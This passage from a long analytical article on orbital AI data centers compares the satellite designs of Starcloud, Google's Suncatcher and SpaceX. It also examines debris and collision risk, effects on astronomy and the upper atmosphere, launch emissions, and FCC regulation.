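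The argument about size is strong, and it also applies to Google, which would need about 130 of its example clusters to reach even 300 megawatts. The 1 percent figure is much less certain, and it comes from a company with a financial interest in it, since the company plans to sell the other 99 percent.

Starcloud now plans to answer queries on separate satellites. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, carried five Nvidia processors, including an H100. On Starcloud-1, the company trained a very small language model and ran Google's Gemma, well before Google launched its own satellite. Engineers had immersed the electronics in a material that melts as it absorbs heat. Like Google's test satellite, Starcloud-1 can't run its chips continuously.

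The next satellite is designed for about 8 kilowatts and pumps liquid from the chips to a large fold-out radiator. It will be followed by Starcloud-3, a 200-kilowatt satellite weighing about 3 tonnes, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Starcloud-3 is shaped to leave Starship through the narrow slot that SpaceX built for Starlink satellites. Johnston says 50 would fit in one Starship. Together they would weigh about 150 tonnes, nearly three times what Starship carried in November 2026.

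Johnston says about 70 percent of Starcloud's engineering time goes into removing heat. He mentions the option of a heat pump, which could take in liquid at 60 °C from the chips and run the radiator at 100 °C. Each square meter of radiator would then emit 57 percent more heat. But a perfect heat pump would need electricity equal to 12 percent of the heat it moves, and a real one might need twice that. In that case, the solar panels would have to grow by about a quarter, while the radiator would shrink by only about a fifth because this electricity also turns into heat. A heat pump therefore makes sense only if radiators are much heavier than panels of the same area.

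The rest of the engineering time goes into making the chips reliable. Starcloud has tested them with protons and heavy ions; Google has not reported heavy-ion tests of Trillium. Johnston treats some of the findings as trade secrets, but he said the H100 had not needed a restart in orbit and that power supplies and solid-state drives might need more attention than the chip.

He also argues that AI work tolerates radiation errors well because its output is random anyway. A chatbot asked twice for a poem, he says, will write two different poems of equal quality. This is too optimistic, because a model picks at random only among words it has calculated to be suitable, and a flipped bit can corrupt that calculation. Many such errors will do no harm, but others could put a wrong figure in a contract or a bug in a program.

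Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts, according to *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026), a skeptical newsletter article. By late November, the agency had approved only one such application, SpaceX's. If each satellite lasted five years, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 a year, which would take 352 Starship flights carrying 50 each. Rising assumes a 100-tonne payload and gets 517.

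Johnston expects orbit to become cheaper than Earth once launches cost about $500 per kilogram, well above Google's threshold of $200. Part of the difference is that Starcloud-3 is lighter for its power. At $500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $1,500 per kilowatt per year over five years, compared with about $2,050 for a Starlink v2 mini. Both figures are within the range that Google's team gives for electricity on Earth. But Johnston treats launch as the main extra cost of orbit, so his estimate has the same weakness as Google's, which leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

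SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, lists an article by Johnston among its sources of market data. Johnston's company needs SpaceX's rockets, and SpaceX benefits if investors believe in orbital data centers, so neither company is a neutral source on the subject.

### What Google gains and loses by sharing jobs

A satellite that holds a whole model sends and receives little besides questions and answers, which today's laser links can easily carry. SpaceX owns the network that takes the answers to the ground. Starcloud and Google would each have to use such a network or build their own links.

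Google's design has the advantage in training because its satellites could exchange results after every step. SpaceX and Starcloud could still train models using DiLoCo, in which each machine trains a full copy of the model and exchanges results less often. A 72-chip machine has more than enough memory to do this for a 100-billion-parameter model. Google's approach would be clearly better only if DiLoCo produced worse models at large scale.

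Separate satellites are also far easier to control. A position error of 100 meters hardly matters when satellites are 4 kilometers apart, but in Google's cluster it could put one satellite in another's place. Under the drag assumptions used earlier, a tumbling satellite would take a little over three hours to drift 100 meters along its orbit but about 20 hours to drift 4 kilometers, which would give operators on the ground time to respond.

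If a Suncatcher satellite holds a twentieth of a model, losing it stops the other 19 satellites until a spare takes over. Losing an AI1 satellite interrupts only its own users, whom SpaceX could move to another satellite. But it also removes 120 kilowatts at once, as much as four satellites the size of a Starlink v2 mini, along with a full rack of expensive chips. Losing a Starcloud-3 satellite removes 200 kilowatts.

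The effect on mass is harder to judge. Each of Google's satellites would need several precise telescopes and power for its links. A large satellite needs little of either, and it spreads the weight of its thrusters and control electronics over more chips. But it has to reliably unfold panels and radiators tens of meters long, and a larger radiator is more likely to be punctured.

For answering queries, one large satellite per job looks like the better design. It needs no new kind of laser and no close formation, and the operator can earn money from the first satellite. Google could also run each of its satellites alone, but it would then have paid for links it didn't need. Google's design makes most sense if customers want to train models in orbit, or if models become too large for one satellite.

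### Google's ties to SpaceX

SpaceX is Google's largest competitor in orbital computing and, through xAI, a rival in AI models. It also launched Google's test satellite and sells computing to Google, and Alphabet owns part of the company. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* puts SpaceX's computing agreements with Google and Anthropic at more than $70 billion if they run their full term.

Google's and SpaceX's plans for orbit depend on the same rocket. Google's forecast of launch prices requires SpaceX to launch about 370,000 tonnes, and SpaceX's Starmind satellites could account for much of that. To meet the FCC's 2035 deadline for the first 100,000 satellites, SpaceX would have to launch roughly 170,000 to 210,000 tonnes. On the Google team's learning curve, that alone would lower the launch price to about $250 per kilogram. Google may therefore need Starmind to succeed before Suncatcher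 becomes affordable.

Even then, SpaceX might keep most Starships for its own satellites, and Alphabet's shares in the company would not make up for the time Google lost waiting for flights.

Starcloud is more exposed because Starcloud-3 is designed to fly only on Starship. Johnston hopes outside customers will be able to book the rocket in 2028 or 2029. Rising quotes him as saying it would be "challenging" for the company if it could not get any SpaceX launches in 2029.

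Google has reduced this risk by ordering a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn. However, a New Glenn flight in April 2026 failed to put its satellite into a stable orbit, and in May an explosion during a ground test destroyed a rocket and its launch pad, according to Rising. Blue Origin is also a competitor. In March 2026 it applied for FCC approval of 51,600 data center satellites under the name Project Sunrise.

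## Debris, crowded orbits and effects on the sky and atmosphere

Google and its rivals want many of the same sunlit orbits, which other satellites and a lot of debris already cross. A fleet large enough to matter for AI would add to that traffic, be visible from the ground, and leave metal in the upper atmosphere as its satellites burned up.

### Why the dawn–dusk band is limited

A sun-synchronous orbit needs one exact tilt at each height, so there are only two dawn–dusk planes, one crossing the equator northbound near 6 a.m. local time and the other near 6 p.m. Operators can shift the crossing time a little or choose another height, but drag is strong below about 500 kilometers and radiation is severe near 1,400.

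The two orbital planes lie close together, but their satellites travel in opposite directions and meet over the equator at a relative speed of almost 15 kilometers per second. Two clusters that each filled in during the other's eclipse season would therefore need to orbit at different altitudes.

Many imaging satellites use sun-synchronous orbits with other crossing times, such as 10 a.m., because the light on the ground stays similar from day to day. All these orbits come together near the poles, where a 10 a.m. satellite crosses the dawn–dusk plane at about 7.5 kilometers per second. In *Google’s plan to put data centers in the sky*, University of Michigan space scientist Akhavan-Tafti (2025) calls sun-synchronous orbit the most congested highway in low Earth orbit.

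### How often debris would hit a cluster

The US Space Force tracks more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball. The nonprofit Secure World Foundation told US regulators in March that just under 15,000 active satellites were in low orbit (*SWF Filing*, 2026).

In a letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) calculated the collision risk for a dead data center satellite that sinks without steering. It assumed the satellite weighs 3 tonnes, one tonne more than SpaceX's advertised power-to-weight ratio implies. From a sun-synchronous orbit at 585 kilometers, the satellite takes 1.9 years to come down and has a 7-in-10,000 chance of hitting a large object. At around 565 kilometers, the yearly risk is nearly 50% higher in a sun-synchronous orbit than in an orbit tilted 30 degrees. Another 20 kilometers of height increases the yearly risk by about a quarter.

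If that trend continues to 650 kilometers, roughly 1,500 large objects are between 600 and 700 kilometers up at any moment. Google's example has 81 satellites. If each had a body of 10 square meters, not counting its thin solar panels, and none ever dodged, a large object would hit one of those bodies about once every 160 years.

Most of the danger comes from debris too small to track. Akhavan-Tafti writes that tracked objects make up less than 1 percent of the lethal ones, which would mean a dangerous hit on the cluster at least every year or two. SpaceX is designing for a far lower risk, less than 1 in 10,000 over a satellite's life, but that figure includes only hits that would prevent the satellite from leaving orbit safely. It excludes hits that would only destroy a few chips or empty a heat pipe.

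Akhavan-Tafti also estimates that Suncatcher would encounter debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds. He gives no calculation, and the figure can't sensibly mean hits. If it means particles that pass through a circle 1 kilometer in radius, about one in 370 would strike a panel, which is about one strike every half hour. Most of these impacts would only pit the surface.

### From one strike to the neighbors

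Akhavan-Tafti warns that an impact could send a satellite "blasting into its neighbors" and start a cascade that wipes out the whole cluster. The danger depends on the size of the debris. An aluminum ball 1 centimeter wide, moving at 10 kilometers per second, has as much energy as 17 grams of TNT and could ruin whatever it hit. But it weighs only 1.4 grams, so it would push a 575-kilogram satellite off course at about 2.5 centimeters per second. The satellite would take half an hour or more to drift 100 meters, giving its neighbors some time to move.

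A 7-centimeter ball at the same speed would deliver about 40 joules for each gram of the satellite, the usual threshold for complete breakup. A ball that size is too small for ground radar to track reliably. Under NASA's standard breakup model, the satellite would break into about 31,000 pieces larger than a centimeter. If the pieces spread evenly in all directions, a neighboring satellite 100 meters away with 10 square meters facing the breakup would take two or three hits on average, and the same satellite at 200 meters would take 0.6.

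Those fragments would typically arrive within a second or two, too soon for anyone to react. But at perhaps 100 to 200 meters per second, a small one would hit about as hard as an air-rifle pellet. It could crack a telescope mirror or puncture a radiator but couldn't shatter a satellite. Larger pieces could do far more damage, and each close neighbor would have up to about a 5 percent chance of being hit by one.

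If one satellite broke up, the debris would probably damage several satellites but not destroy all 81 at once. The surviving satellites would still have to leave, because every fragment's new orbit would initially pass through the point of the breakup. Dense fragments could stay in orbit for decades.

### Dodging as a group

The whole cluster can move together to avoid a tracked object. If all the satellites change speed by the same amount in the same direction, their positions relative to one another hardly change, so the laser links can keep working.

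Given a day's warning of a possible collision, the cluster can move 2 kilometers from its expected position by changing its speed along the orbit by 8 millimeters per second. A 0.1-newton thruster needs about 45 seconds to change a 575-kilogram satellite's speed by that much. Returning to the original position brings the total velocity change for the maneuver to about 31 millimeters per second. SpaceX's satellites averaged roughly 40 avoidance maneuvers each in 2025. At that rate, the cluster would need about 1.2 meters per second of velocity change a year for avoidance, less than it needs to overcome drag.

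Precision is harder to achieve. If one satellite's thruster pushed 1 percent more than its neighbor's, the two satellites would drift about 20 meters apart in a day, so each would need a small correction afterward. There could also be more than 40 warnings, because an object that safely misses one side of the cluster may threaten the other.

Akhavan-Tafti recommends onboard sensors that detect small debris and let the satellites move like a flock of birds. This looks unworkable for debris too small to track. Even if a satellite spotted a fragment 1,000 kilometers away, it would have only 100 seconds to move, and the same thruster could shift it less than a meter in that time. Shielding and backup parts would help more.

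Google has not described how a cluster would avoid debris. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention debris only as one of several practical considerations in satellite design. SatNews' *Google Addresses Orbital Debris Risks for Project Suncatcher AI Constellation* (2026) attributes its points to "industry analysis" rather than to Google, despite its title.

### From one gigawatt to terawatts

A gigawatt would require 36,000 satellites of 28 kilowatts each, more than twice as many as were active in low orbit in March 2026. The table compares fleets of different sizes, assuming that every satellite lasts five years and then burns up, and that Google's weigh 575 kilograms.

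| Fleet | Satellites | Power | Mass burning up each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's example cluster | 81 | 2.3 MW | 9 tonnes |
| One gigawatt | 36,000 | 1 GW | 4,100 tonnes |
| SpaceX's sun-synchronous orbits, if full | 598,720 | 72 GW | 359,000 tonnes |
| One terawatt | 36 million | 1,000 GW | 4.1 million tonnes |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues may be right that the dawn–dusk band has enough physical space for terawatts. With one cluster every 10 kilometers, a single orbit would hold about 4,400 clusters with a combined power of 10 gigawatts. A hundred such orbits, stacked 2 kilometers apart, would supply a terawatt and span 200 kilometers of altitude.

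Such a fleet would be hard to keep safe. Even at Turyshev's target failure rate of 1 to 3 percent a year, a fleet of 36 million would produce 360,000 to 1.1 million dead satellites annually, most of which would sink through the orbits below them. By SpaceX's figures, a tumbling 28-kilowatt satellite would take around six years to fall from 650 kilometers. Larger satellites would reduce the number needed, but a terawatt would still take more than 8 million of SpaceX's 120-kilowatt model.

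Other companies' satellites would also pass through Google's altitude. SpaceX's planned sun-synchronous orbits lie at 565 to 585, 707 to 744 and 967 to 1,002 kilometers, so Google's altitude falls in a gap between them. But if SpaceX launched all one million planned satellites, at least 800,000 would operate above that gap. They would cross it on the way up and again on the way down, making nearly 900 crossings a day.

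### What people and telescopes would see

People see satellites when the ground is dark but sunlight still reaches the satellites. A satellite at 650 kilometers stays lit until the Sun is about 25 degrees below the horizon for someone directly beneath it, which is after the sky becomes fully dark at 18 degrees.

For much of the year, a dawn–dusk orbit stays close to the boundary between day and night. Seen from the equator, its satellites are high in the sky around sunrise and sunset but only about 8 degrees above the horizon once the sky is dark. Near the December solstice, part of a 6 a.m. orbit passes over the night side of Earth, and sunlit satellites would pass overhead in a fully dark sky between about 36 and 53 degrees north.

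A cluster 2 kilometers long would look about a third as wide as the Moon, so a telescope could record up to 81 streaks in one exposure. If clusters totaling a gigawatt shared one orbit, a cluster would pass every 13 seconds. The solar panels would be edge-on to the ground, which should make the satellites dimmer than their size suggests.

Satellites can also leave streaks in images from space telescopes. In *Nature* in 2025, Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues simulated 560,000 satellites, about as many as companies had proposed by then. They found that the satellites would leave streaks in about 40 percent of the Hubble telescope's images and more than 96 percent of those from three other telescopes. SpaceX's filing alone covers nearly twice as many satellites as the simulation. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval of SpaceX's plan, according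 to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

### Metal and exhaust in the upper atmosphere

When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into tiny oxide particles, which can drift down into the stratosphere and may promote chemical reactions that destroy ozone. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles they had sampled in the stratosphere contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft.

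José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up on reentry. At that ratio, a gigawatt of Suncatcher satellites would add about 490 tonnes a year. In a 2025 study, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the effects of releasing 10,000 tonnes a year and found that parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to 1.5 °C and winds around the South Pole slowed by about a tenth. Google's fleet would release that much at about 20 gigawatts, or at 10 if AI hardware doubled the satellites' weight per kilowatt.

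These are early results from models, and the effects on people at the surface are much less clear. But the results make it hard to treat burning up as a harmless way to dispose of millions of satellites. To protect people on the ground, SpaceX designs its satellites so that no surviving piece lands with more than 15 joules of energy, but a satellite that burns more completely leaves more metal in the air.

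Rockets release soot and other pollutants as they climb. Laura Revell and colleagues calculated in 2025 that about 2,000 launches a year would thin the ozone layer by about 0.3 percent on average. Much of that loss would come from chlorine released by solid-fuel rockets. Starship burns methane and releases no chlorine, but it produces some soot, which warms the air far more in the stratosphere than near the ground.

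### Carbon, land and water

Robin Ohs and colleagues, in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), estimated the carbon emissions of computing in space from launch to reentry. Even with optimistic assumptions, they found emissions up to ten times those of equivalent computing on Earth, mainly because of launch and reentry. But Ablimit Aili and colleagues argued in *Nature Electronics* the same year that solar power could make up for launch emissions within a few years.

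Carbon dioxide emissions from launch depend heavily on how much the rocket carries. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane per flight, which produces about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it carries 200 tonnes of satellites that weigh 41 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, the launch adds about 14 grams per kilowatt-hour over five years. With the 52 tonnes that Starship carried in November 2026, it adds about 54 grams. US electricity averages around 370 grams, and solar farms on the ground average around 40, including manufacture.

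Launch emissions alone therefore don't rule out a climate benefit over today's grid. But they weaken the climate case for orbital data centers over ones powered by new solar on Earth, especially since these figures leave out soot, methane leaks and the manufacture of a new satellite every five years.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say computing in orbit would minimize the use of land and water on Earth. At one liter per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure for evaporative cooling, a one-gigawatt data center uses 8.8 billion liters of water a year, about as much as the homes of 80,000 Americans. Powering it from desert solar farms would take about 16 square kilometers of panels, plus the space between them. Live Science reports that people living near xAI's data center in Memphis also worry about the effect of its pollution on their lungs.

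Data center operators on the ground can save most of their cooling water with closed cooling systems, though these use some extra electricity. They can also build where land is plentiful. Nobody yet has a comparable way to remove metal particles from the stratosphere. On present evidence, saving land and water is a weak environmental argument for moving gigawatts of computing into orbit.

### Which rules apply

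No international body assigns places in low orbit. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates radio frequencies and records the orbits in which satellites use them. It also sets deadlines so that countries can't reserve frequencies for satellites they never launch. The FCC's deployment schedule for SpaceX sets similar deadlines.

This system fits orbital data centers poorly because they would send most of their data by laser, which needs no radio license. Secure World Foundation points out that physical crowding, rather than radio interference, could become the limit.

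In the United States, the FCC has required operators since 2022 to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission. A dead Suncatcher satellite might miss that deadline by about a year if it relied on drag alone. Each satellite must also have no more than a 1-in-100 chance that small debris will prevent its disposal, and less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting someone on the ground.

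Limits set for each satellite can still allow many failures across a large constellation. Secure World Foundation calculates that if 99 percent of a million satellites leave orbit as planned, 10,000 do not. Collision estimates also depend on how much of each satellite is counted. SpaceX counts only 100 of each satellite's 800 square meters because its tests found that impacts on the solar panels create little debris. Counting the panels in full would make the estimated risk up to eight times as high, well above the usual limit of 1 in 1,000.

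### What regulators have decided

In January 2026 the FCC approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on another 14,988, which SatNews (2026) describes as intended for orbits above 600 kilometers. The agency delayed that decision partly because of concerns about safety at higher altitudes and the new satellites' short record in orbit, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*.

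Ten months later, the FCC approved SpaceX's data center satellites, including some in orbits well above 600 kilometers. Secure World Foundation had recommended approval in stages, with each stage depending on results from the last. The FCC instead set deployment deadlines, which push SpaceX to launch quickly.

The approval lets SpaceX use its assigned radio frequencies only for backup and emergencies, and requires it to stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may move some old satellites into higher orbits or orbits around the Sun instead of burning them up. Moving them would keep their metal out of the atmosphere, but Secure World Foundation warns that these disposal orbits could fill with objects that stay for a very long time.

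The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It approved the plan without an environmental review (Common Dreams, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*, 2026), and opponents are looking for ways to overturn the decision (Pultarova, *Pollution and collision risks*, 2026). The president has ordered the Commerce Department to design a process for approving space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, possibly including orbital data centers.

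By May, SpaceX had given the FCC detailed collision estimates only for satellites below 600 kilometers, and it proposed to file the rest before launching any higher. Google plans to fly Suncatcher at 650 kilometers, above the range those estimates cover.
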